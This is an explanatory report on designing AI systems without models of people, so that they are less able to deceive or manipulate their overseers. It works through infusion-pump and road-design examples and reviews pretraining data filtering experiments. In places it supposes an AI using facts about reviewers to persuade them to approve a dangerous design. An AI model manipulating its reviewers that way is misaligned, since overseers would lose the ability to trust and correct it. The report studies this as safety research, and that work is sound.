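# Dividing Design Work Between an AI That Does Not Model People and Human-Factors Specialists

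## The proposal and where it comes from

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building AI systems that are very good at science and engineering but know little or nothing about people. Their main reason is that a system without this knowledge should be worse at deceiving or manipulating anyone. But most engineering problems involve people as patients, operators or users, so someone has to supply the knowledge the system lacks. Human-factors specialists are the obvious candidates because they already do this for human engineers. A hospital infusion pump is a convenient example of how the work would be divided.

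An infusion pump delivers fluids, such as nutrients and drugs, into a patient in controlled amounts. A trained user (on a ward, usually a nurse) programs the rate and duration through a software interface, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Infusion Pumps*. Much of the machine is ordinary mechanics and electronics. According to older FDA guidance, a piston, roller or peristaltic mechanism moves the fluid using electrical or mechanical power, and the device may detect air or a blockage in the line and sound an alarm. An engineer could specify these parts and functions in millilitres, pascals and volts without mentioning a nurse.

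In *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, the FDA describes a screen that doesn't make the units clear, so the user enters a weight in pounds when the pump requires kilograms. On another pump, the "Start Infusion" key is next to the "Power" key, and a user who means to start treatment turns the pump off. Faults like these are common. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, including deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The agency traced many of these events to deficiencies in design and engineering, which can also cause user errors. A later notice, FDA (2014), listed human factors among the most frequently reported pump problems, along with software error messages.

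The two halves overlap more than this suggests. The FDA files one case under battery failures even though nothing is wrong with the battery. A patient comes back from a walk and forgets to plug the pump in, the low-battery alarm is too quiet for anyone to notice, and the pump shuts down. The software also belongs to both halves, since in many pumps, according to the FDA, it controls the user interface, the pumping mechanism and key safety functions.

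Under the proposed division of labour, specialists study the nurses who will program the pump and the patients who will depend on it. They then write a *brief*, a problem statement that translates each human requirement into a technical one. The AI system receives the brief and returns *candidate designs* for the mechanism, the electronics and the software. The specialists judge the candidates, testing mock-ups with nurses if necessary, then revise the brief and send it back. Each cycle is a *round*, and the rounds continue until the specialists accept a design or give up. None of the authors below sets out this scheme in full. It results from taking their proposals seriously and asking who does the remaining work.

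### Terms, and the specialists' jobs

The term *human model* comes from Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). In this report, it means whatever inside an AI system lets it predict human thought, approval or behaviour. Their example is a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. A system trained on enough letters and arguments will acquire a human model even if nobody decided to build one as a separate component.

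A *human-blind model* is an AI system trained to solve technical problems without knowledge of how people think and behave. Stricter versions also lack knowledge of human bodies. An *unrestricted model* is trained on general text and so learns a great deal about people.

*Human factors*, also called ergonomics, is the discipline that fits equipment, tasks and environments to human bodies, abilities and habits. On the pump, an ergonomist considers how far apart the keys sit, whether the screen shows the unit, and whether long fingernails wear the print off the keys. In one example from the FDA's collection, the pump displays a warning that the syringe holds too little for the programmed dose, with a prompt to press "Confirm". It is unclear whether pressing it acknowledges the warning or accepts the settings. An ergonomist would discover this ambiguity by watching nurses use the pump.

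The clinician knows what the drug does and what a ward is like. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Glossary* defines a "smart" pump as one that alerts the operator when a setting falls outside pre-configured limits. Choosing those limits for each drug requires the clinician's knowledge, as does judging how long a patient can safely go without the infusion while staff find a charger.

A behavioural scientist would worry about how nurses respond to the pump's alarms on their hundredth shift rather than their first. The FDA notes that false alarms can make users less sensitive to all alarms, and people come to ignore warnings that appear too often. Bench tests of the pump can't show how many false alarms a nurse will put up with before she stops looking, because that depends on habit.

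### Three proposals and what each would withhold

The idea has at least three sources in AI safety, and they differ in what they would keep from the system.

The oldest is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie". (A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user.) *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, defines it as an AI that does not model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talking about what goes on inside the head. The genie may have crude models of people, and even a somewhat richer model of what its programmers intend, provided that this is too poor to let it manipulate them. The limit applies to every kind of mind, including its users, its programmers, other AIs, distant superintelligences and, to some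 extent, itself. The genie can still model matter and technology, which according to the article should be enough for some very consequential work. The definition also allows it to know the anatomy of a forearm vein, because a human body is a material object.

Arbital sketches two ways to build an AI that does not model people. In one, the AI notices when a modelling problem might become a problem about minds, and diverts it to the approved class of models. In the other, the designers work with a known algorithm that does not improve itself, and shape it so that it never has much ability to model people. The first route needs a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human or anything that humans partly affect, which for a pump on a hospital ward includes nearly everything that happens to it after it leaves the factory.

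In a comment on the same article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction makes the safety problem much easier. A division of labour could weaken the first of these objections, because the specialists are meant to recover some of the lost effectiveness.

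Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the boundary differently. They counted as a human model anything a system learns from people's stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, as well as anything that imitates human thinking. The restriction therefore covers the training signal as well as the subject matter, so a system that had read no psychology could still violate it if its developers trained it on human ratings. Several leading safety methods of the time violate the restriction. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that human modelling is built into its basic set-up. They offered no design of their own but asked for more engineering research without human models. They suggested that a system raised in a computer-generated virtual environment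 would be less likely to develop such models than one raised on human text and video. They also argued that it is important to do human modelling very well if it is a good idea, and best not to do it at all if it is a bad one.

Evan Hubinger's "STEM AI" withholds the most from the model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a model that learns purely from abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. Its developers use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a model computes internally, to make sure that it is not thinking about anything outside those problems. This excludes people, as well as law, history, hospitals and the model's own situation. It is unclear whether it also excludes human bodies. The word "abstract" suggests that it does, but Hubinger's examples of what the approach could deliver include protein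 folding and cures for major illnesses. Hubinger acknowledged that confining a model to such problems could massively limit its usefulness.

None of these authors discusses medical devices. Their definitions nevertheless imply fairly definite answers for the pump:

| What the model might learn | Behaviorist genie | No human models | STEM AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The width of a fingertip | Allowed | Allowed | Only if the problem set contains it |
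| How often nurses silence an alarm without looking | Allowed, if the approved class includes crude statistics | Withheld | Withheld |
| What a nurse is thinking when she silences it | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Which designs the reviewers tend to approve | A crude version at most | Withheld | Withheld |

The second row matters most for the specialists because it is the kind of fact a behavioural scientist would want to pass on. With a behaviorist genie, she could perhaps put the figure straight into the brief. With either of the other two, she would first have to turn it into something like a maximum rate of false alarms, without mentioning the nurse.

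### Who writes the task down

Kumar and Garrabrant called the problem that the specialists are meant to solve "usefulness". A system that learns from human preferences picks up information about what would be useful as it learns, but other systems must get this information some other way. Even if somebody built a system that excels at theorem proving or at manufacturing with atomic precision, they wrote, it would not be obvious how to get from there to a better future. They held that either humans on their own or systems that also do not model humans must convert useful tasks into "well-specified, human-independent tasks".

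The main example, the mass transit system of a new city, shows why this is hard. The system is for people to ride, so it is difficult even to state the problem without saying something about the riders.

The specialists are an answer of the first kind, which relies on humans on their own. For the misplaced Power key, the requirement "Nurses should not switch the pump off when they mean to start it" refers to nurses, intentions and mistakes. An ergonomist could replace it with a minimum distance between the Power key and any other key, a two-second press before the power cuts out, and memory that keeps the settings when the power is off. The memory is for nurses who still make the mistake, since the FDA reports pumps that lose their settings when someone turns them off. A human-blind model can design to all three requirements without any information about their purpose.

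Yudkowsky later described nearly the same arrangement in a work of fiction, where a careful civilisation lists the rules for an emergency AI of limited scope. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the passage. One rule, "behaviorism", bans modelling other minds in accurate detail. Under another, "operator-looping", the human operators should do any vital piece of the thinking that they can do themselves, provided they can understand it and their involvement does not slow the system down until it is useless. Both conditions also apply to specialists who write briefs.

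Kumar and Garrabrant themselves raised a serious argument against relying on people for this. Explicit specifications are fragile because they usually leave out something that people care about. This is one reason safety researchers moved towards indirect specifications, which leave more of the interpretation of a task to the machine. If an ergonomist's brief for a pump omits that nurses wear gloves, an unrestricted model may well guess it, but a human-blind model will not, and the keys will be too small. Giving the specialists' job to a second AI would not easily solve this, since Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how an AI could translate vague tasks into correct specifications without modelling humans.

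The matter has had little discussion since. Bensinger (2021) published *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a long conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who was more sceptical of the approach. In his summary, Shah wrote that systems that do not model humans would probably struggle with many useful tasks, and that the conversation had mostly not discussed this. He did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

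### What exists today

The closest thing to a working example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, the system compares similar sequences from different organisms and uses the similarities and differences to work out the structure. Working from these sequences gives it no opportunity to learn what people think. It does cover the human body, at least at the molecular scale, since its predictions include every protein the body makes, according to Fortune (2025).

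Human scientists do the rest of the work. When the AlphaFold partners recently added almost two million predicted protein complexes to the public database, The Scientist reports, a team at the European Bioinformatics Institute tested measures of how certain each prediction was and redesigned the interface researchers use to reach the results. The whole database now holds over 260 million predictions, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 3 million researchers have used it. More than 40,000 papers cite the original work directly, and 30% of them concern disease, according to Fortune. So a system that has no information about patients has been useful to researchers who study disease.

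AlphaFold is only a partial example, though. Biologists had posed the problem of protein structure some fifty years earlier in terms that did not involve what people want, so nobody had to write a brief, and researchers could check the answers by laboratory experiment. AlphaFold is also narrow and could not design a pump or any other device. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a more capable successor for drug design, claiming more than double the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on one difficult benchmark, but that system is also limited to biochemistry.

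Nobody appears to have trained a *broad* human-blind model. A search of preprints and the web found no general language model whose developers had kept knowledge of people out of it, though the search was not exhaustive and a company could have an unpublished one. Developers usually include material about people even when they are aiming for technical skill. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words) from web pages, books, news, academic papers and public code, and put extra weight on science, mathematics and programming only at a later stage. The closest experiments removed other subjects from the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material on biological weapons risks.

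## Which facts about people a technical brief can carry

An ergonomist can turn the requirement "nurses should not switch the pump off by mistake" into a minimum distance between two keys. Many human requirements are harder to convert, either because they depend on facts about people that the AI is not supposed to have or because they can't be reduced to a number that stays correct when the design changes.

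### Bodies, behaviour and minds

Facts about bodies concern size, strength, the senses and how organs work. Facts about behaviour record what people do without explaining it, and facts about minds concern what people notice, believe, want and intend. The last two can be closely related. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), a handbook for American road designers, describes a study in which drivers tried to hold 60 mph with the speedometer covered. They averaged 57 mph on an open road and 53 mph on a road lined with trees. Those averages are facts about behaviour. The handbook's explanation is that trees streaming past at the edge of vision make drivers feel they are going faster, which is a fact about minds.

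A model that has the width of a fingertip is still human-blind in the ordinary sense, because the width can't be used to predict what the person will do. Only the stricter versions of human-blindness, which also exclude facts about the body, would rule out that measurement. Every version rules out information about what drivers believe.

Facts about behaviour are harder to classify. Taken literally, the two averages are a very small human model, since they let a system predict something that people do, but they predict almost nothing else. A developer could reasonably allow a few dozen such figures in a brief while refusing a textbook of traffic psychology, just as Yudkowsky's genie may have crude models of people but not detailed ones. The difference is one of degree, and the proposals don't specify how many such figures are too many.

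Most facts about bodies would not help anyone manipulate a person, but they can help someone injure one. For example, anyone who knows the right dose of a drug also has a rough idea of a harmful one. Facts about sedative doses could also help someone manipulate a patient, because sedatives change what the patient will agree to.

Facts about people's behaviour can be enough to manipulate them, even without a theory of the mind behind it. The National Academies report that stripes painted across a road at shrinking intervals raise drivers' estimates of their own speed, though perhaps only for drivers who don't know the site. An agency that paints the stripes is mildly manipulating drivers, for a benign purpose, by giving them a false impression. A system could use the same method knowing only that stripes reduce speed.

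The stripes fact is fairly harmless because it is narrow. It would not help a system persuade a reviewer to approve a dangerous pump. Facts about what reviewers look at, whom they trust and which pages they skip would be more useful to it for that, and a pump brief needs none of them. A specialist should therefore check both what a fact is about and whom it is about. Facts about users and facts about reviewers can't be separated perfectly, since tired reviewers probably skim warnings much as tired nurses do.

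### Fixed numbers

The simplest human requirement is a fixed number, such as the farthest a seated operator can reach, the grip force a weak hand can manage, or the loudest a motor may be beside a sleeping patient. Designers take many of these numbers from anthropometric tables, which list body measurements by percentile. They use a small person's arm length to set a reach and a large person's shoulder width to set the width of a gap.

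Road engineers have long used numbers of this kind to calculate *stopping sight distance*, the length of road that drivers must be able to see if they are to stop before hitting something. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), in *Stopping Sight Distance*, adds the distance a car covers before the driver brakes to the distance it covers while braking:

SSD = 1.47Vt + 1.075V²/a

Here V is the design speed in miles per hour, t is the time in seconds between seeing the obstacle and braking, and a is the deceleration in feet per second squared. The factor 1.47 converts miles per hour to feet per second. The second term is the braking distance from mechanics, speed squared over twice the deceleration, with the same conversion built in. TxDOT uses 2.5 seconds for t and 11.2 ft/s² for a. At 60 mph, the car travels 220.5 feet before the driver brakes and another 345.5 feet before it stops,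 for a total of 566 feet.

The reaction time in this formula is a fact about drivers, and the deceleration largely is too. TxDOT chose 11.2 ft/s² because about 90% of drivers brake harder than that, and because drivers can keep control of the steering on a wet road at such rates. That deceleration is 0.35 g, and most vehicles can manage twice as much, 0.7 g, in an emergency stop, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) in *Engineering and Technical Concepts*. Engineers use a third fact about people, the height of the driver's eyes, when they check whether 566 feet of road is visible over the top of a hill. They assume that the eyes are 3.5 feet above the road.

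None of these values describes a typical driver. FHWA calculated the distance an average driver would need to stop, using a reaction time of 1.1 seconds and much firmer braking. At 60 mph, that distance is little more than half the official one. *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) presented new constants based on recordings of ordinary drivers in crashes and near-crashes. A committee of the association that publishes the national design manual has accepted the new constants in concept.

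| Assumed driver | Reaction time (s) | Deceleration (ft/s²) | Distance at 60 mph (ft) | Distance at 70 mph (ft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current standard | 2.5 | 11.2 | 566 | 728 |
| Proposed standard, rural or high-speed roads | 2.2 | 11.8 | 522 | 673 |
| Average driver (FHWA, rounded) | 1.1 | 17.7 | 320 | 415 |

So a fixed number in a brief has a percentile and a date, even if the brief omits them. The date matters because people and their equipment change. Savolainen, Gates and colleagues (2024) undertook the research behind the new constants, reported in *Acceleration, Deceleration, and Stopping Sight Distance Criteria for Geometric Design of Highways*, because vehicles, vehicle technology and the driving population had changed.

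A human-blind model can use the 2.5 seconds correctly without any indication that the figure refers to a driver. But it may treat the resulting distance as a stricter requirement than the evidence supports. James Rosenow, a design engineer at the Minnesota Department of Transportation, pointed out in the same presentation that the stopping-distance model has no known direct relationship to crash records. An engineer who knows this might ask for an exception rather than cut through a hill to gain the last ten feet of visibility. A human-blind model with only the number would make the cut, unless the specialist had also written down how much a shortfall matters.

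### Human facts already inside technical texts

The reaction time is at least easy to recognise as a fact about people. Other human facts have names that suggest pure physics. To hold a car on a curve, the banking of the road and the friction of the tyres must together supply enough sideways force, and FHWA gives the relation as

0.01e + f = V²/15R

where e is the banking in percent, f is the side friction and R is the radius in feet. A designer looks up the maximum permitted f and works out the tightest curve allowed. It would be natural to suppose that this maximum is the point where the tyres begin to slide. In fact, engineers set it to keep the people in the car comfortable, and the values come from research on blindfolded passengers in the 1940s. FHWA itself doubts that they still apply to modern cars.

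"Design speed" has a similar history. In 1936, according to FHWA, it meant the highest reasonably uniform speed that the faster group of drivers would adopt. A 1938 version excluded "the small percentage of reckless ones". Today it means a selected speed that designers use to determine the features of the road, and the definition no longer mentions drivers.

A driver's eye height depends on the seat and the car as well as the driver's body. The National Academies note that engineers have adjusted the figure they use for it from time to time as vehicles changed. Savolainen and his co-presenters now propose raising it from 3.5 to 3.75 feet, after estimating eye heights from headrest positions in more than 2,600 vehicles.

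A developer who trained a model only on engineering standards would still be giving it information about people (whether filtering could remove it is a separate question). Most of this information is harmless. For example, nobody could use a side-friction factor to manipulate a motorist.

The missing labels can still cause technical mistakes. A model that treats the maximum side friction as a property of rubber and asphalt will be wrong about tyres. Good tyre data would show that tyres grip much better than the road standards allow, and a capable system might infer from this that the limit comes from the comfort of whoever is in the car. An accurate label such as "comfort limit" would avoid the error, but it would also reveal that the car contains something that can be uncomfortable.

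### Response functions

The specialist needs a response function rather than a single number when people differ in ways that matter to the design, or when the same person reacts differently in different conditions. A response function is a rule that takes the relevant conditions as inputs and returns the human quantity.

A driver's reaction time depends on visibility and on whether the driver expects the obstacle. The National Academies warn that engineers should not view 2.5 seconds as "a fixed human attribute". Their handbook gives 1.6 seconds when an unexpected obstacle is clearly visible, and 5 seconds or more when visibility is poor. At 60 mph, a car travels 441 feet in 5 seconds, so a driver who meets an unlit obstacle at night could use up most of the standard 566-foot stopping sight distance before braking. In one test-track study that Savolainen and his co-presenters cite, younger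 drivers took an average of 0.72 seconds to brake for an object they expected and 1.10 seconds for one that surprised them.

Overtaking gives another kind of response function, because drivers complete the manoeuvre faster when they are short of time. In a study described by the National Academies, drivers who returned to their own lane with more than 10 seconds to spare averaged 12 seconds on the wrong side of the road, while those with less than 5 seconds to spare averaged 6.8 seconds. A specialist could give a model these figures without mentioning fear.

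#### Two patients and one drug

Medicine has a well-known response function in the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which clinicians use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Muscles produce a waste product called creatinine, and the kidneys remove it from the blood. The formula estimates how many millilitres of blood plasma the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

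Weight is in kilograms, and creatinine is the blood concentration in milligrams per decilitre. For women, the clinician multiplies the result by 0.85.

A man of 30 who weighs 80 kg and a woman of 80 who weighs 50 kg can both have a creatinine level of 1.0, but his estimated clearance is 122 ml per minute and hers is 35. She probably has less muscle and so produces less creatinine, which means that her kidneys are removing it more slowly if the level in her blood is the same as his.

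Suppose the infusion pump delivers a hypothetical drug that leaves the body only through the kidneys, at the same rate as creatinine, and the clinician wants a steady concentration of 5 mg per litre. (Real drugs are more complicated.) The pump must replace the drug as fast as the kidneys remove it, so the infusion rate is the target concentration multiplied by the clearance, or about 37 mg an hour for the man and 11 for the woman. If a nurse gave her his dose, the concentration in her blood would climb to about 17 mg per litre, more than three times the target.

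The clinician can put everything the model needs to design the pump's dose calculation in the brief: the formula, the range of each input, the target concentration and the permitted error. The model could design the calculation even if the inputs were called x₁ to x₄.

Using a formula that estimates kidney function from age, sex and weight does not require a human model as defined here, because nothing in the formula predicts what a patient thinks, approves of or does. By that standard, a system that knows a great deal of physiology can still be human-blind. Stricter versions of the standard would rule this out, and they have some merit. A system could learn from the formula that its users age, come in two sexes and have a typical range of weights, and a large collection of such formulas would describe the human body quite thoroughly. But that description would still be of little help in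 persuading people. The case for withholding physiology rests mainly on other dangers, such as poisons, or on the worry that physiology overlaps with psychology in areas such as pain, sleep and sedation.

The boundary would move if the same drug came as a tablet, because the concentration in the blood would also depend on how many tablets the patient forgot to take. The brief would then need a fact about behaviour.

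Withholding all facts about patients' bodies also leaves the model unable to detect absurd inputs. If a nurse mixes up pounds and kilograms, as in the FDA's example, the woman's weight of 110 pounds is entered as 110 kilograms, and her estimated clearance and dose both more than double. Someone who knows what an 80-year-old's kidneys are usually like might notice the error. A strictly human-blind model would need the specialist to supply plausible limits for every input and for the result.

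### People who adapt to the design

Drivers respond to the shape of the road, unlike the patient's kidneys, which don't respond to the shape of the pump. Suppose engineers provide the standard distance for 60 mph all along a new highway, and drivers find the road so comfortable that they drive at 70. The formula now requires 728 feet, about 160 feet more than many of them will have.

This would be less disastrous than it sounds because the constants are cautious. Savolainen and his co-presenters used the recorded crashes and near-crashes to calculate how much distance different drivers need to stop. At 60 mph, about 3% of drivers need more than the 570 feet that engineers provide after rounding up. At 70 mph, just over 10% do, since the driver at the 90th percentile needs 579 feet. The extra speed therefore uses up much of the safety margin and roughly triples the share of drivers who could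 not stop in time.

It is harder to know how much faster people actually drive on a more generous road. The National Academies describe two mechanisms that affect speed. Narrow lanes require constant small steering corrections, and drivers slow down to save effort. Drivers also form expectations about a comfortable speed from the look of the road, and wide, high-standard roads can make them underestimate how fast they are going.

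The measured effects of lane width on speed vary a great deal. On rural two-lane highways built to a high standard, widening the lane from 3.3 to 3.8 metres is associated with a 1.78 mph increase in speed, according to the National Academies. If drivers on the 60 mph road sped up by that much, they would need another 27 feet to stop. For freeways, FHWA estimates that narrowing the lanes from 12 to 10.5 feet slows free-flowing traffic by 6.6 mph. An increase of 6.6 mph from 60 mph would add about 105 feet to the stopping distance.

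On city streets, wider lanes may not increase speeds. The National Academies' *Designing for Target Speed, Volume 1* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,838 stretches of street with kerbs and speed limits of 25 to 40 mph. Each extra foot of lane width was associated with an increase of 0.01 mph, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judging by the standard error, the true effect on these streets is unlikely to exceed 0.2 mph per foot. The analysis could detect the effects of other road features, such as speed humps, where speeds were about 4 mph lower. However, it held the total width of the street and the number of lanes constant, so it can't rule out that drivers respond to a street that is wider overall.

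An older study, *Effect of Narrower Lane Width on Traffic Operations for Urban Midblock Segments* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2017), found that traffic was faster in 11-foot lanes than in 12-foot ones. However, 10-foot lanes did seem to slow traffic on streets with speed limits of 40 and 45 mph. The results varied widely from one data set to another.

There is less evidence on how sight lines affect speed. The Institute of Transportation Engineers' *Setting Speed Limits* lists long sight distances among the cues that may suggest a higher speed than the designers intended, but gives no figure. The National Academies describe a study of 176 curves on rural highways, where speed depended mainly on the curve's radius and less on how far drivers could see. If longer views do make people drive faster, an engineer who lengthens the view for safety loses some of the benefit.

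Lane width alone would not turn a 60 mph road into a 70 mph road on any of these figures, but several generous features together might. On bends, observed speeds routinely exceed the design speed, according to FHWA. The comfort limits there are so conservative that drivers can go faster in good conditions. Changing the posted limit would not easily correct the problem, because on most highways it shifts the speed of the faster drivers by only 1 or 2 mph, according to the National Academies.

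A written brief can sometimes account for adaptation. On curves, statistical models based on radius, angle and length typically account for more than 80% of the variation in speed. A specialist could give such a model to a human-blind system, which would calculate the expected speed for each curve it proposed and check the sight distance against that speed. On straight roads, speed is much harder to predict, according to the National Academies. The specialist has no comparable model to provide, and an estimate of lane width's effect on speed taken from another kind of road could be wrong by several miles per hour.

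Sometimes the brief gives the model the wrong variable to adjust. Drivers who want to overtake can judge the distance of an oncoming car reasonably well, but not its speed, and they misjudge the time available however far they can see. The National Academies conclude that longer sight distance can't compensate for this, and suggest controlling speeds or changing the site so that drivers judge speed better. A human-blind model asked to prevent overtaking crashes by adjusting sight distance would keep searching for a sufficient distance, though none exists.

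### A test for the specialist

A specialist can decide what to write down by imagining two very different designs that both satisfy the brief and asking whether people would act the same way with each. In practice this means asking three questions about each human quantity.

1. Is the quantity the same for every design the model might return, and for everyone who will use it? If so, or if one cautious percentile covers everyone, the specialist can write it down once as a number. Key spacing on the pump qualifies.
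2. Does it vary with something measurable about the person or the conditions, but not with the design? The specialist can then write a function once, along with its units and the range over which it holds. The kidney formula qualifies.
3. Does it vary with the design? The specialist can still write a function if somebody has measured the response across the whole range of designs that the model is free to explore, as on bends. Otherwise any number in the brief is provisional, and the specialist has to observe people using each serious candidate design before accepting it.

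The pump's false-alarm limit falls under the third question. The number of false alarms a nurse will tolerate depends on how loud, frequent and informative the alarms are, and the model is designing those features. So a limit measured on last year's pump may not hold for the new one.

Some requirements only appear to belong under the first question. One is the memory that keeps the pump's settings when the power is off. Once nurses learn that the pump keeps its settings, some may start using the Power key to silence alarms quickly. The drug would stop flowing each time, and an ergonomist who had only watched nurses use the old pump would have had no reason to expect this habit.

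## Whether training can remove knowledge of people and keep technical skill

Writing a brief in purely technical terms makes sense only if somebody can build a human-blind model that is still good at engineering. The most direct approach is *pretraining data filtering*, in which developers remove the unwanted subject from the training text before pretraining begins. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text and picks up most of its knowledge. Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but a little further training usually brings it back. Researchers have tried removing knowledge of medicine, weapons-related biology and viral proteins, so the evidence about removing knowledge of people is indirect.

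### How filtering works

The method has four steps.

1. Label the text. A pretraining corpus is far too big for people to read, so developers label a sample and train a small, cheap classifier to label the rest. Rathi and Radford drew on a sample of 128,000 documents. For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues first searched for about 6,000 suspicious terms, which takes very little computing. In one version of their filter, a classifier then checked the documents that contained at least two of those terms.
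2. Remove what the classifier flags. Document filtering discards the whole page, while token filtering discards only the flagged words or parts of words. Developers can put a blank marker in place of each flagged token (removal), or leave the token visible without training the model to predict it (masking).
3. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining text. Filtering has to start early. When Rathi and Radford delayed it until 40% of the way through training, it became about ten times less effective.
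4. Train a twin of the same size on the same amount of unfiltered text, and compare the two. The filtered corpus is smaller, so developers have to top it up. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this by starting from a larger pool of documents.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford ran the experiment closest to the one needed for a human-blind model. They removed medicine from a corpus of educational web pages and tried to keep biology, the most closely related subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

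The researchers measured how well each filtered model predicted medical articles, then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered one. With document filtering, it would need about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

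Token filtering did better than document filtering because medical content is scattered across documents. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter has to let a lot of medical content through. It also removes a lot of other material, since about half the tokens in the documents it flagged were not medical.

The 7,000-fold figure makes the loss look larger than it is. Prediction improves slowly as developers add computing, so a moderate difference in prediction can correspond to a very large ratio of computing. Exam results show more clearly what the models had lost. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects.

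When the models had to answer medical questions in their own words, they often produced fluent nonsense. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The filter had removed the relevant medical text but left plenty about social problems, which the model drew on. A human-blind model might make the opposite mistake and use facts about the loudspeaker to explain why nurses silence an alarm.

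Rathi and Radford also varied how much text they removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, in models with 521 million parameters. When token filtering and document filtering made the models equally worse at medicine, token filtering did less damage to their performance in biology. But the filters that removed the most text made the models worse at everything.

Another group has since repeated both kinds of filtering and published the losses as numbers. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much less probability each filtered model gave to the correct answers in exam questions, compared with its unfiltered twin. A higher number means a greater loss of ability:

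| Model size and filter | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 521 million, documents (20% of tokens) | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 521 million, tokens (15%) | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 |
| 1,030 million, documents (20% of tokens) | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| 1,030 million, tokens (20%) | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

The loss in biology was roughly a third of the loss in medicine in every row. That is tolerable if biology is a side interest. For a human-blind model, the neighbouring subjects would include interface design, alarm design and accident analysis. Designing an infusion pump requires all of these, so a similar loss would make the model worse at the work the specialists want it to do.

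A more encouraging finding came when Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals on other questions. They suspect it had simply learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. A human-blind model might learn in the same way to pass questions about people back to the specialists. But it would probably be bad at choosing which specialist, because the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

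### What the medical filter would catch

Rathi and Radford based their definition of "medical" on the topics in medical exams. It includes symptoms and treatments, drugs, human physiology, neurology, and medical devices and procedures. It excludes psychology, psychiatry, public health, healthcare policy and everyday references to the body. For someone designing a pump, this is close to the reverse of what a human-blind model requires:

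| Knowledge relevant to the pump | Medical filter | Filter for a human-blind model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the kidneys clear a drug | Removes | Keeps, except in stricter versions |
| How an infusion pump works | Removes | Keeps |
| The width of a fingertip | Probably keeps | Keeps, except in stricter versions |
| Why tired people ignore alarms | Keeps | Removes |
| What persuades a reviewer to approve a design | Keeps | Removes |

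A study of nurses who ignore pump alarms would be hard for the medical filter to classify, since it concerns both a medical device and psychology. Otherwise, the filter would remove most of a model's knowledge of pumps and leave most of its knowledge of how to manipulate people. So the experiment is evidence that filtering can separate two related subjects, but not much evidence of how well it would separate engineering from knowledge of people.

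### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were larger, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The strongest filter discarded every document with two or more of the listed terms. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text.

Filtering brought the models close to chance on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, but had little effect on most tests of general ability. According to the team's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the strongest filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects. A version with a gentler filter in the final stage largely avoided this drop. The team had not expected the models to perform so well after losing around a tenth of their documents.

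Anthropic's results were weaker. On a similar test, where guessing would score 25%, Chen and colleagues lowered accuracy only from 33.7% to 30.8%. They found no significant loss of useful abilities at that setting, but more aggressive filtering harmed performance, mainly in chemistry and biology. The two projects used different models and filters, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the results show that a filter can work as intended and leave most of the targeted knowledge in place.

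The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* most relevant to the specialists was an open-book exam. It used 1,000 questions that another AI model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one.

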